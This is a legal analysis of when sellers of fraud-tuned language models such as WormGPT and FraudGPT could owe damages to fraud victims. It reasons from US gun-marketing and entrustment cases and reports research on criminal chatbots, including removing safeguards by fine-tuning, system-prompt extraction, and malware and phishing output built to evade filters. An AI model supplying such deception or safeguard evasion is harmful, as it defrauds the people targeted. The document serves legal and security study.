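# Seller liability for fraud-tuned AI models: negligent marketing, negligent entrustment and the firearm cases

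## A seller, a criminal buyer and a victim: the legal question

The legal question is when a company that supplies a language model built for deception must compensate the people its customers defraud. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers in ordinary language. A seller makes a fraud-tuned model by training a language model further, or configuring it with standing instructions, so that it is good at deceiving people for money. Criminals have bought such models, including WormGPT, since 2023. Some sellers publicly describe theirs as general helpful assistants.

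In the United States this is mainly a question of tort law, which lets people harmed by what a Lawfare article calls "negligent or dangerous activities" sue for compensation. Most tort law is state law, so the answer may differ from one state to the next. The fraudster always owes the money back, but victims can seldom find the fraudster, and the seller may be the only party they can reach who has any money. No court appears to have decided a case against the seller of a fraud-tuned model, so lawyers argue by analogy, especially from suits against gun makers and sellers. In those suits, American courts have disagreed for decades about a seller's responsibility for a buyer's crime.

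### How the model reaches the criminal

A developer first trains a base model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how the developer starts with a vast array of more or less random numbers, called weights or parameters, and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next piece of a text well. Fine-tuning comes afterwards. In its oldest form, people train the model further on examples that pair a request with the answer they want. For a fraud-tuned model, the pairs might be a victim's doubts and the replies that overcame them. A cheaper method is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that steers the model in every conversation without changing its weights.

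A developer's control over its base model depends on how it released the model. Under closed release, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model only over the internet. Even fine-tuning happens on the developer's system, and the developer can watch for suspicious use and cut a customer off. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with modest technical skill can download a copy and fine-tune its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Once someone has tuned the model, a host rents out the computers that run it, a reseller may find customers and take payments, and a buyer uses it. One firm can fill several of these roles.

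In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes an open-weight model for general use. A firm downloads it, fine-tunes it on scam scripts, runs it on rented servers and sells subscriptions to it as a "helpful assistant for everyone". One subscriber uses it to take $80,000 from a retired person. The subscriber then disappears, and the retired person sues.

Whom the retired person can sue successfully turns on how much each defendant knew and how near each stood to the subscriber.

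| Defendant | In the invented example | In the gun trade |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing seller | The firm, if it knows that its subscribers are fraudsters | A dealer who sells to someone he knows to be a straw purchaser, a person buying for somebody who may not buy |
| Careless seller | The firm, if it takes anyone's money and does not look | A dealer who asks nothing when one customer keeps buying pistols by the dozen |
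| Remote supplier | The developer of the base model | A manufacturer that sells to wholesalers and never meets the customer |

The firm appears in two rows because its place depends on the evidence, including its choice of training material. A firm that gathered scam scripts knows what the tool is for, though it may know nothing about a particular subscriber. A pistol has lawful uses, so a gun dealer's suspicion usually has to come from the customer. Whether a court would accept knowledge of the tool in place of knowledge of the buyer is an open question. The retired person could fairly argue that a model trained on scam scripts has few honest customers, perhaps a bank training its staff to spot fraud.

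Commentators disagree about the liability of remote suppliers. When California legislators proposed SB 1047, a bill under which liability tended to start with the company that trained the model, Meta objected that many different actors build an AI system. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts this objection where a user retrains a model on a private computer in order to misuse it. Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model into a bad diagnostician. The university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that a court would make the developer pay unless it had some reason to suspect the university beforehand.

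Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is more willing to extend liability up the supply chain. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn workers about asbestos parts that another company added later. On that reasoning, the developer of an image generator might have to warn or build in safeguards once it learned that people were fine-tuning it on child abuse material. The analogy is weaker for the invented example, because the equipment in *DeVries* needed asbestos to work as intended and no general model needs scam scripts. California's Supreme Court also refused, in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable in a comparable asbestos case. The developer in the example is the hardest of the three to hold liable, at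 least until someone shows that it knew what the firm was doing.

### What the retired person must prove

Courts have generally refused to impose strict liability, or liability without fault, on people who sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court held that strict liability requires the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of the product. A victim therefore usually has to prove fault, ordinarily through a negligence claim. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a textbook chapter, lists the four elements of that claim as duty of care, breach, causation and damages.

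A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a person, and the judge decides whether the defendant owed one. Breach is a failure to act as a reasonable person would have, and a jury usually decides whether it occurred. The retired person might argue that a reasonable firm would have checked who its subscribers were. The damages are easy to count, but the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for a loss of money alone.

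To prove causation, the victim must show that the conduct actually led to the loss and that the link is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause). Ramakrishnan stresses that the careless aspect of the conduct must also be what caused the injury. If the firm's fault was its failure to check subscribers, the retired person must show that a check would have stopped this fraudster. The firm will answer that the fraudster would have signed up under a stolen name, or written equally good messages with an ordinary chatbot.

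Courts sometimes ease this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. That would help the retired person a good deal, since the complaint against unscreened sales is that they make fraud more likely. Evidence of how the model was used also matters. A firm that runs the model on its own servers can log what a subscriber did with it, but the developer of a downloaded copy has no such records.

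The subscriber's crime is another obstacle to the victim's claim. Judges often treat a deliberate crime by an independent adult as a new cause that displaces the earlier carelessness, or they rule that the defendant had no duty to prevent it. They worry about the effect on ordinary commerce. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that judges consult but need not follow, says it is "somewhat foreseeable" that some people who buy cars and guns from shops will misuse them. The drafters still thought it troublesome to let juries decide, shop by shop, whether the seller should have screened its customers. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not find out whether a buyer has a valid driver's license.

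The same body of law contains the retired person's best reply. Under section 449 of the earlier Restatement (Second), a defendant who was negligent because their conduct created the risk of a crime is not excused when someone commits that crime. Florida's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), recognizing that anyone who holds anthrax must take care to keep it from a thief who would kill with it. The comparison is limited, because anthrax is very different from a chatbot subscription and people died. Still, the two lines of authority show what the parties would dispute. The firm would argue that it sells a product for the general public, and the retired person would point to the scam scripts.

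### Entrustment, marketing and knowing help

Plaintiffs have three main ways to connect a seller with a buyer's crime, and each calls for different evidence.

A negligent entrustment claim concerns one particular buyer. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second), which the Vermont Supreme Court quotes in *Vince v. Wilson*, a person who supplies a "chattel", meaning a movable object, is liable for physical harm if that person knew or had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. The rule developed in cases about cars. In one case the Vermont court describes, a father was held liable because he had paid for a car for a son he knew to be an irresponsible driver. Plaintiffs later used the rule against businesses. *Negligent Commercial Transactions* (1988), a law review note, lists suits against sellers and lessors of tar kettles, construction cranes and gasoline.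 Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide from a gun-control group's lawyers, reports that courts have also held gun dealers liable. In the invented example, the retired person would need evidence that the firm knew or had reason to know that this subscriber was likely to misuse the model, such as a support request asking how to get a victim past a bank's fraud warning.

Section 390's "reason to know" standard covers a seller who already has the warning signs, but it does not require a seller to look for them. Section 308, which Penn State's *Negligent Entrustment* sets beside section 390, is broader in two respects. It reaches a person who "should know" of the danger, and it covers letting someone use a "thing" that stays under one's own control. A subscription fits that description better than a sale does, because the firm still runs the model and can shut the account.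 This argument rests on the text of the two sections, and a court might well answer that both were written with physical danger in mind.

In a negligent marketing claim, the plaintiff argues that the defendant advertised or distributed a lawful product in a way that carelessly put it in criminal hands. The plaintiff need not show what the defendant knew about any one customer. Evidence against the firm might include advertisements placed where fraudsters gather, anonymous payment, and unanswered complaints. The theory fits claims against careless sellers and can in principle reach a remote supplier, but it asks courts to recognize a duty to the public at large, which judges hesitate to do. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports a related objection from a Supreme Court justice, in a case on another theory, that Mexico was blaming the gun industry for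 practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit.

A defendant who knowingly and substantially assists another person's wrong is liable for that wrong as an aider and abettor. The firm would therefore answer for the fraud itself, where loss of money is the normal harm, but the plaintiff must prove the firm's state of mind. In the Mexican case, *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the opinion. A summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organization, distinguishes affirmative, intentional assistance from mere indifference. Under that distinction, aiding and abetting exposes knowing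 sellers to liability but mostly not careless ones.

### What a motion to dismiss decides

Many rulings in this field come before any facts have been proved. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations. The defendant may then file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no claim even if those allegations were true. The judge decides the motion without hearing witnesses. If it succeeds, the claim usually ends unless the plaintiff can repair the complaint or win an appeal. If it fails, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery matters most in suits against a knowing seller, because the proof of what the seller knew is likely to be in its own messages.

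The Supreme Court rejected Mexico's suit at the complaint stage because the complaint did not "plausibly allege" that the manufacturers had aided unlawful sales, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, by contrast, a federal trial judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company was at fault. Surviving a motion to dismiss shows only that a claim is legally possible, but it often improves the chance of a settlement. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims over AI misuse at this stage so that developers do not withhold useful abilities for fear of suits, but calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be held responsible for misuse.

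### Why guns, and where the comparison strains

Gun cases are the usual comparison because they also involve a seller whose product is legal to sell, a buyer who commits a crime with it, and a victim who never dealt with the seller. They have also produced rulings on duty, proximate cause and knowledge, while other trades have produced only scattered ones. The comparison is weakest on three points. First, a gun is a physical object, which is what section 390 was written for, whereas a model is software that one firm can supply to thousands of subscribers at once. Second, gun dealers need a federal license, must keep records and must run background checks, so a victim can often point to a specific rule that the dealer broke, but no general license governs the sale of a language model. Third, guns injure bodies, the harm that negligence law protects against most readily, while the retired person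 has lost money. The victim of a fraud-tuned model does have one advantage, because the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), the 2005 statute that bars most suits against the gun trade over criminal misuse, covers firearms and ammunition and does not protect software sellers.

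## WormGPT and its successors: what was sold and how it was advertised

A seller using the name "Last" began selling WormGPT in June 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021, so Last did not need to deal with EleutherAI to use it.

Last openly advertised WormGPT for illegal use. Krebs on Security (2023), a news site on computer crime, quoted the launch advert, in which Last offered an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". Last claimed buyers could do anything "blackhat" (hackers' slang for criminal) with it. At launch Last also wrote, "We are not responsible if you use this tool for doing bad stuff." In July the security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice,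 and the company's researcher called the result "remarkably persuasive".

Last charged €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro. The number of buyers is less certain. Last told Krebs on Security that roughly 200 people had paid. WormGPT's Telegram channel gained 5,000 subscribers within days, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2023), but subscribing was free, and researchers and journalists could join too.

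Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, a study from Indiana University, found two cryptocurrency addresses that received 84 payments worth $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. Some of this money may have gone to an impostor, since the researchers paid for access through a WormGPT website and never received it. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* records that on July 21 Last had told followers that the project had no website, and that anyone selling outside its two official forum threads was a reseller or a scammer.

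### "Uncensored, not blackhat"

On August 8, 2023, Krebs on Security identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. In an interview, Morais said that other coders had done most of the work. His defense came close to calling the model "neutral", though he does not appear to have used that word. He said that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI", listed lawful uses such as setting up firewalls and analyzing networks, and wanted people to see it as uncensored, not blackhat. The service's Telegram channel had carried the same message in late July. By then the original advert was gone, and a new one offered the "Best GPT Alternative Without Limits".

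Other statements undercut this defense. In late July, Last still assured forum users that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. Morais also said that the service had begun to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and was working on blocking fake-invoice emails. A victim's lawyer could cite those restrictions to argue that he knew what customers wanted and could have refused it from the start.

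The project closed within a day of the article. In a farewell letter, which Outpost24 quotes, Last blamed media attention and described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". He wrote that anyone could get results as good or better elsewhere. A seller could make the same point in a lawsuit to dispute causation.

### The name outlives the product

FraudGPT appeared on July 22, 2023, while WormGPT was still on sale. Its seller, "CanadianKingpin12", advertised it in a Telegram channel where he also offered money laundering and services for using stolen payment cards. He described himself as a mere go-between and told buyers, "I hold no responsibility for how you utilize this tool." According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, the adverts claimed more than 3,000 users at $90 a month, which would have meant $270,000 a month, many times what Lin and colleagues traced to WormGPT. A possible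 explanation from Outpost24 is that the same seller had boasted of over 3,000 sales of illegal goods since 2019.

Sancho and Ciancaglini found no proof that FraudGPT worked. They suspected that it passed customers' requests to ChatGPT or Google's chatbot through stolen accounts. Starting on August 3, the seller deleted all traces of his AI adverts. Outpost24 could not establish why.

New sellers soon took over the WormGPT name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes two versions launched on BreachForums, another criminal forum, one by a user called "xzin0vich" in October 2024 and the other by "keanu" in February 2025. Customers used both through a Telegram chatbot. Simonovich bought access to each version and got it to reveal its system prompt and other details. He concluded that the first ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral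 AI, and the second on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both system prompts told the model to behave as WormGPT. He thought xzin0vich had probably also fine-tuned the Mixtral version on criminal material, but he did not see any training data.

xAI was better placed than the other supplier to stop the misuse. Simonovich told The Record that the company could in theory recognize the seller's instructions in its own traffic and cut off access, although the seller might return under another account.

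WormGPT 4 followed in September 2025. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that its sellers advertised it on Telegram and criminal forums, and promised "an AI without boundaries" on a website. They would not say which model they used. A year's access cost $175, less than a third of what Last had charged in 2023, and the $220 lifetime plan included the source code.

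| Product | On sale from | Underlying model | Price | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | GPT-J | €100 a month, €550 a year | About 200 paying customers, by the seller's count |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | Unknown, probably an ordinary chatbot | $90 a month, $700 a year | More than 3,000 users, by the seller's count |
| WormGPT (xzin0vich) | October 2024 | Mixtral | Subscription or single payment | About 7,500 channel members |
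| WormGPT (keanu) | February 2025 | Grok | Subscription or single payment | No figure |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Undisclosed | $50 a month, $175 a year, $220 for life | 571 channel subscribers |

### How well the products worked

The Indiana University study is the most systematic test of what buyers received. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand, which left 25 listings for 14 services. They added 198 free chatbots that users had set up for malicious purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites that host custom chatbots.

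The researchers asked each seller for a free sample and paid if they could not get one. They obtained nine of the 14 services. One seller grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third product through the products' websites but received nothing. The study therefore cannot show how well WormGPT or FraudGPT performed.

Of the nine services the researchers obtained, six ran on OpenAI's models and one, FreedomGPT, ran on an open-weight version of Meta's Llama that would answer anything. The researchers did not identify the model behind the other two. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working, although OpenAI had not targeted them.

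To test quality, Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' own adverts and ran each one three times on every service. WolfGPT wrote the best phishing emails, messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. Two-thirds of its emails were properly formed, easy to read and able to pass a spam filter. No other service exceeded 27%, and four scored zero. WolfGPT did better partly because its emails were shorter, averaging 67 words against 196 for the rest, which left fewer suspicious words for the filter to catch. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse on nearly every measure than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

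The researchers then showed emails to 83 American adults. The participants recognized 78% of the phishing emails that the services had generated, but only 69% of older ones that people had written before such models were available. They were on their guard, and also wrongly suspected more than a third of the genuine emails. The test left out senders' addresses, which often reveal a fraud. Even so, the result would have helped a seller in 2023, because a victim would have struggled to show that the tool made the fraud more convincing. It is much weaker evidence about later products that run on stronger models.

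The study also bears on what counts as a fraud-tuned model. Of the 212 services and free chatbots, 93% would write malicious code, but only 42% would write phishing emails and 17% would build scam websites. Many sellers were offering a model that would not refuse requests, which is different from a model that is good at deceiving people. A victim would have to show that the seller's model was good at deceiving people, or find other evidence of the seller's intent.

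### The market in 2026

By June 2026 most of the market consisted of wrappers, which pass a customer's requests to an existing model with some added instructions. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes sales organized much like an ordinary software company's, with subscriptions, private support channels and delivery over Telegram. Entry-level access costs a few dozen dollars and professional systems can cost thousands, but prices change with every takedown and change of name. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services. Some criminals instead buy stolen accounts for ordinary AI products.

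Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro had reached a similar view at the end of 2025. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, they found no criminal group that had built its own model and ran it on its own machines. Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, is advertised as such a model, but their tests pointed to mainstream models from companies such as Google. They see a more stable market than Rapid7 does, with a handful of established sellers replacing the new names that used to appear every week. Both companies sell protection against cybercrime and so have some interest in making the threat look large, which makes their doubts about the products more credible.

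Scammers have also long targeted the buyers. Kaspersky's *WormGPT mimicking phishing scams surface on the darknet* (2023) described fake WormGPT sales pages aimed at would-be customers. *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, from the security company Sophos, reported that forum users called WormGPT itself a scam. A criminal can't defraud anyone with a product that never arrives, so a victim has to prove that the product existed and worked before the seller's intentions matter.

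Free tools add a further difficulty because there may be no sale on which to base a claim and no revenue from which to pay a judgment. Anyone can download KawaiiGPT, and its maker takes no payment. Unit 42 reported that it had over 500 registered users in late 2025, by its maker's count.

### Evidence of a seller's aim

A victim who sues for aiding and abetting must show that the seller knowingly helped the fraud. *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* raised the same question of knowing help. The products above provide several kinds of evidence on this question, some much more useful than others.

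A seller's own adverts are the most direct evidence. The seller known as Last promised illegal uses in plain words, and CanadianKingpin12 put "fraud" in the product's name. A seller may answer that this was showmanship. WormGPT's operators made a similar excuse on its channel, saying they had once used the name "blackhatgpt" as a joke. The excuse is weak because the joke was made to an audience on a hacking forum.

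The place of sale helps to identify that audience. FraudGPT's adverts appeared beside offers of money laundering, where legitimate customers were unlikely to look for a writing assistant. An advert on Hack Forums is weaker evidence, since hobbyists and security researchers also read the site, and the use of a Telegram channel is almost no evidence by itself.

Tuning data could be stronger evidence than any advert, because a seller has to choose it. ReversingLabs, citing SlashNext, reported that WormGPT's training had emphasized material about malware, but the model's maker kept the data sets secret. Unit 42 repeats an allegation that the data sets included phishing templates. No outsider has published the data, so a plaintiff would probably need a court order to see it.

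Standing instructions are easier to obtain, as Simonovich showed, and the seller usually wrote them. They are also easy to change, so a plaintiff would want dated copies. Within days of Simonovich's first success, keanu's chatbot was running on different instructions, including a new order not to reveal them. The wording also matters, since an instruction to answer every question is consistent with selling to people who merely dislike refusals, while an instruction to win a lonely person's trust before asking for money is not.

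Price and payment method are weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues found that WormGPT, FraudGPT and XXXGPT used web shops that took cryptocurrency, which makes buyers harder to trace, but lawful businesses accept it too. Price is slightly stronger evidence. WormGPT cost about five times as much as a ChatGPT subscription and ran on a far smaller model, so its customers were presumably paying for what ChatGPT would refuse to do. The size of an order can be stronger evidence than its price, as in the case of the fake-ID website OnlyFake, discussed below.

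Customer support messages can show what a seller knew about a particular buyer, because a seller who helps a customer get a scam working learns what that customer is doing. No one has published a language-model seller's support messages, although Rapid7's account suggests that many sellers have them.

Differences between what a seller tells the public and what the seller tells customers can connect the other evidence. WormGPT is the clearest example among language models. Its maker, Last, spoke publicly of helping security researchers but promised undetectable malware on the forums. Disclaimers may also hurt the sellers who write them. A defrauded person never agreed to Last's "not responsible" notice, and the notice suggests that Last expected misuse. Deleted adverts are more ambiguous, because a seller might remove them out of guilt, fear of the police or embarrassment.

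### Sellers with a lawful public face

The hypothetical firm that sells a "helpful assistant for everyone" to fraudsters is harder to find in the record. WormGPT began as an openly criminal product and only later tried to look respectable. Later use of the name has gone further in that direction. In 2026 a listing on Product Hunt, a website for new software, advertised *WormGPT AI* as an "uncensored" assistant "for cybersecurity professionals". The listing does not show who uses it. Sophos found a similar description of HackBot, a free tool that its maker shared on a criminal forum as an aid to security testers.

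Haotian AI, a Chinese-language product, changes a person's face during a live video call. WIRED's *The Ultra Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025) reported that it has a website but promotes itself mainly through a Telegram channel, which had more than 20,000 subscribers and provided technical support. It also reported that the company marketed the software to "pig butchering" groups, who build a false friendship or romance online and then steal the victim's savings through a fake investment. The reporters traced at least $3.9 million in payments, many linked to wallets with alleged criminal ties. The main channel disappeared after they contacted Telegram.

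404 Media obtained and used the software for *‘HELLO BOSS’* (2026), which reported that the company demonstrated Haotian as a way to impersonate an American police department. The face-swapping probably came from free, open-source tools, so customers were really paying for technical support. These findings are strong evidence of whom the company wanted to serve, but weaker evidence that it posed as a respectable business, since it seems to have made little effort to hide its market.

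OnlyFake used AI to produce images of identity documents. IAPP's *Website produces fake IDs using 'neural networks'* reports that after 404 Media exposed the site, its operators declared themselves "against fraud" and called the images "intended for legal use only". Biometric Update's *Guilty plea in OnlyFake digital ID scheme* reports that the site took cryptocurrency and gave discounts on packages of hundreds or even thousands of IDs. Few lawful customers could need that many. The site's creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud involving identity documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Like earlier prosecutions over remote-access software, his case was criminal, so it did not decide whether a seller must compensate the people its customers defraud.

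*Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the research group C4ADS with the Associated Press, describes a network of opaque companies that have built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software designed to help scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal organizations run large-scale online fraud. For language models, these companies are the nearest match to the hypothetical firm in what they sell and to whom. There still appears to be no well-documented case of a language-model seller that offered a general assistant to the public while knowingly supplying the same product to fraudsters.

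## Hamilton v. Beretta: do makers owe the public careful distribution?

Crime victims sued gun makers in the 1990s for negligent marketing because the makers had published nothing like WormGPT's forum adverts. The victims had to persuade judges that a maker owes a duty of care to the public at large. The leading case on that theory began in January 1995, when relatives of people killed in handgun shootings sued 49 manufacturers in federal court in New York.

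### The theory and the 1999 verdict

The jury considered seven shootings, and the police had recovered the gun in only one. Stephen Fox, the one victim who survived, was 16 when a friend shot him in Queens and left a bullet lodged in his brain. Fox testified that he had seen the friend buy a small handgun from the trunk of a car. The seller apparently said it came from "the south". The police found a .25 caliber cartridge case but never found the gun, so Fox could not name its maker.

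The plaintiffs argued that the makers fed an illegal market by shipping more guns to southeastern states with weak gun laws than lawful buyers there wanted, and that traffickers carried the surplus north. Guns left the lawful trade through straw purchasers, gun show sales, and federally licensed dealers who kept no shop. The plaintiffs said a maker could have closed some of these routes by supplying only dealers with a stocked shop, training sales staff to spot straw purchasers, and limiting how many guns one customer could buy.

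Some of the best evidence came from inside the industry. Judge Jack Weinstein's opinion in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (1999) records that a former Smith & Wesson executive testified that makers could drop retailers whose guns kept turning up in crimes, just as they already dropped retailers who undercut their prices. Sturm Ruger's general counsel testified that since 1985 the company had required its distributors to sell only to dealers with stocked shops.

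After a four-week trial, the jury found 15 of the 25 remaining makers negligent, and Sturm Ruger was not among them. It found that nine of the 15 had proximately caused at least one plaintiff's injury, but it awarded damages only to Fox and his mother, whose losses it put at $4 million. Three makers of .25 caliber pistols each owed a part equal to its share of the national handgun market: 0.23% for American Arms ($9,000), 6.03% for Beretta ($241,000) and 6.80% for Taurus ($272,000). In total, the family would have received about an eighth of the $4 million.

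Weinstein upheld the verdict. He described a limited duty that required makers, when selling to their wholesalers, to take reasonable steps to keep guns from people likely to misuse them. He reasoned that makers understood the risks of their products better than anyone and had enough power over their distributors to reduce those risks. He also thought the jury's care in distinguishing between makers showed that the duty would not ruin the industry, since a company could escape liability by selling responsibly.

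No New York court had recognized such a duty, however, and Weinstein recommended that the federal appeals court refer the question to the state's highest court. The Second Circuit did so in August 2000. Judge José Cabranes (2000) objected, writing in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* that his colleagues were shifting their own work onto New York's judges.

### New York's answers

The Second Circuit asked the New York Court of Appeals whether the makers owed the plaintiffs a duty of reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns, and whether a court could divide liability by market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the court unanimously answered no to both.

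Judge Richard Wesley began his analysis of duty with the rule that foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty of care. A defendant is liable for negligence only if it owed a duty to the injured person in particular, and it generally has no duty to control what other people do, even if it could. New York makes exceptions where a relationship gives the defendant actual control over the wrongdoer, as an employer has, or an obligation to protect the victim, as a railroad has toward its passengers. These relationships also limit who can sue. For instance, a landlord must maintain the building's locks for its tenants but does not owe that duty to a passerby whom an attacker drags in from the street.

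The gun makers had neither kind of relationship. Any of thousands of shooting victims might sue them, and at least a wholesaler and a retailer stood between a maker and the shooter, often along with later owners or a thief. The court mentioned Katina Johnstone, one of the original plaintiffs, whose husband was shot dead with a stolen revolver. Its lawful owner had reported it missing after a burglary two weeks earlier, which careful distribution by the maker would hardly have prevented.

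The court left open the possibility of a duty in other cases, but said that liability this broad required a "more tangible showing" that the makers were "a direct link in the causal chain" and could realistically have prevented the harm. Fox's evidence fell short. He could not show that the gun had come from a source that careful distribution would have affected. Weinstein himself had put the extra risk from negligent marketing at 33%, so the gun was more likely than not to have reached the street anyway. The plaintiffs also had no statistics showing that the kinds of dealer they wanted the makers to drop supplied more than their share of crime guns, and dropping those dealers would certainly have ended many lawful sales.

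Wesley also wrote that a maker might owe a duty, under a form of negligent entrustment, if it knew or had reason to know that a particular distributor was consistently selling substantial numbers of guns to traffickers. In a footnote he cited federal figures for 1998, in which 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns traced to current dealers. Those dealers might have sold more guns than others, or lost more to theft. But he wrote that if investigators eventually identified a core group of corrupt dealers, "this might alter the duty equation." He also accepted that a supplier can be liable for complicity, citing a case in which a chemical maker supplied a retailer it knew meant to sell illegal firecracker kits.

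A New York appeals court later applied the direct-link test in *Williams v. Beemiller*, in which a shooting victim sued the maker, distributor and resellers of the gun. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the judges added a passage on *Hamilton* after further argument. They let the negligence claim continue because the plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had sold the gun used in the shooting to a straw purchaser they knew was supplying criminals.

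### Why market share did not work

Market-share liability is an exception to the rule that a victim must show who caused the injury. New York had adopted it for DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that injured their children years later. The pills were identical and records had often been lost, so each maker paid victims in proportion to its market share.

The court refused to extend this to guns for several reasons. Guns are not interchangeable, and a bullet or cartridge case often reveals the caliber and sometimes the maker. The makers had also distributed their guns in very different ways, so a large, careful company would have paid more than a small, reckless one that had created more of the danger. In August 2001 the Second Circuit applied the New York ruling in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* and held that the makers owed no duty.

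### Adverts and the killer's choice: Merrill v. Navegar

Fox lost partly because nobody could identify the gun, but victims in California lost even though they knew who had made the weapons. On July 1, 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9 pistols made by Navegar, a Miami company. Navegar advertised the pistol in magazines such as *Soldier of Fortune*, promised "excellent resistance to finger prints" in one version of its brochure, and told retailers that its weapons were "as tough as your toughest customer".

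Justice Ming Chin, writing for the majority in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001), rejected the claim mainly because a California statute barred suits that called a gun's design defective on the ground that its dangers outweighed its benefits. He regarded the victims' claim as that argument under another name. A software seller could never have relied on this statute. The legislature repealed it in 2002 and amended the civil code to require ordinary care in marketing guns.

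Chin's reasoning about the adverts matters more for other products. The victims had told the courts that they were not claiming that any particular advert had persuaded Ferri. Chin held that the evidence would have been insufficient anyway, because nothing showed that Ferri had seen the fingerprint claim or the "toughest customer" slogan. Ferri had not asked for the TEC-DC9 by name in the shops. The police found a Navegar brochure in his apartment, but he had probably received it after he bought the gun, because it had a single fold, like the brochures the company packed in the box.

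The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Ferri's apartment also contained several magazine issues with full-page adverts for the pistol. But the police had kept only a few of the magazines, and none of those contained a Navegar advert.

Chin contrasted an earlier case in which a doctor had prescribed a dangerous antibiotic by name after visits from the manufacturer's salesmen, so a jury could reasonably infer that the promotion had worked. On this reasoning, an inflammatory advert supports a victim's claim only if some evidence connects it to the criminal's choice of product.

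Justice Kathryn Werdegar, the only dissenter, thought the adverts were relevant for another purpose, to show what Navegar knew about its customers. She believed a jury should decide whether the company had been careless to sell such a gun to the general public instead of only to the police and the military.

### A distribution claim survives: Ileto v. Glock

Victims did better when they could trace the path of one gun. In August 1999 Buford Furrow, whom federal law barred from having firearms, wounded five people at a Jewish community center near Los Angeles and then killed Joseph Ileto, a postal worker. The victims sued the makers and distributors of his guns.

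According to their complaint, Furrow's Glock pistol had belonged to a police department in Washington State, which found it too small and traded it in through a local gun shop within a week of buying it. The shop sold it to a self-described collector, who sold it to another collector at a gun show in Spokane, where Furrow allegedly bought it without a background check. The victims alleged that Glock encouraged police trade-ins to supply this second-hand market, and that it kept supplying distributors after federal investigators told the company that those distributors were supplying criminals.

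The trial judge dismissed the case, but in *Ileto v. Glock Inc* (2003) a divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed her decision as to Glock, its distributor RSR and China North, which made the rifle that killed Ileto. Judge Richard Paez, writing for the panel, distinguished *Merrill* because the victims were challenging a distribution system, not a gun's design, and *Hamilton* because they had alleged the direct link that Fox could not prove. The panel upheld the dismissal of claims against the companies whose guns Furrow had carried but apparently not fired.

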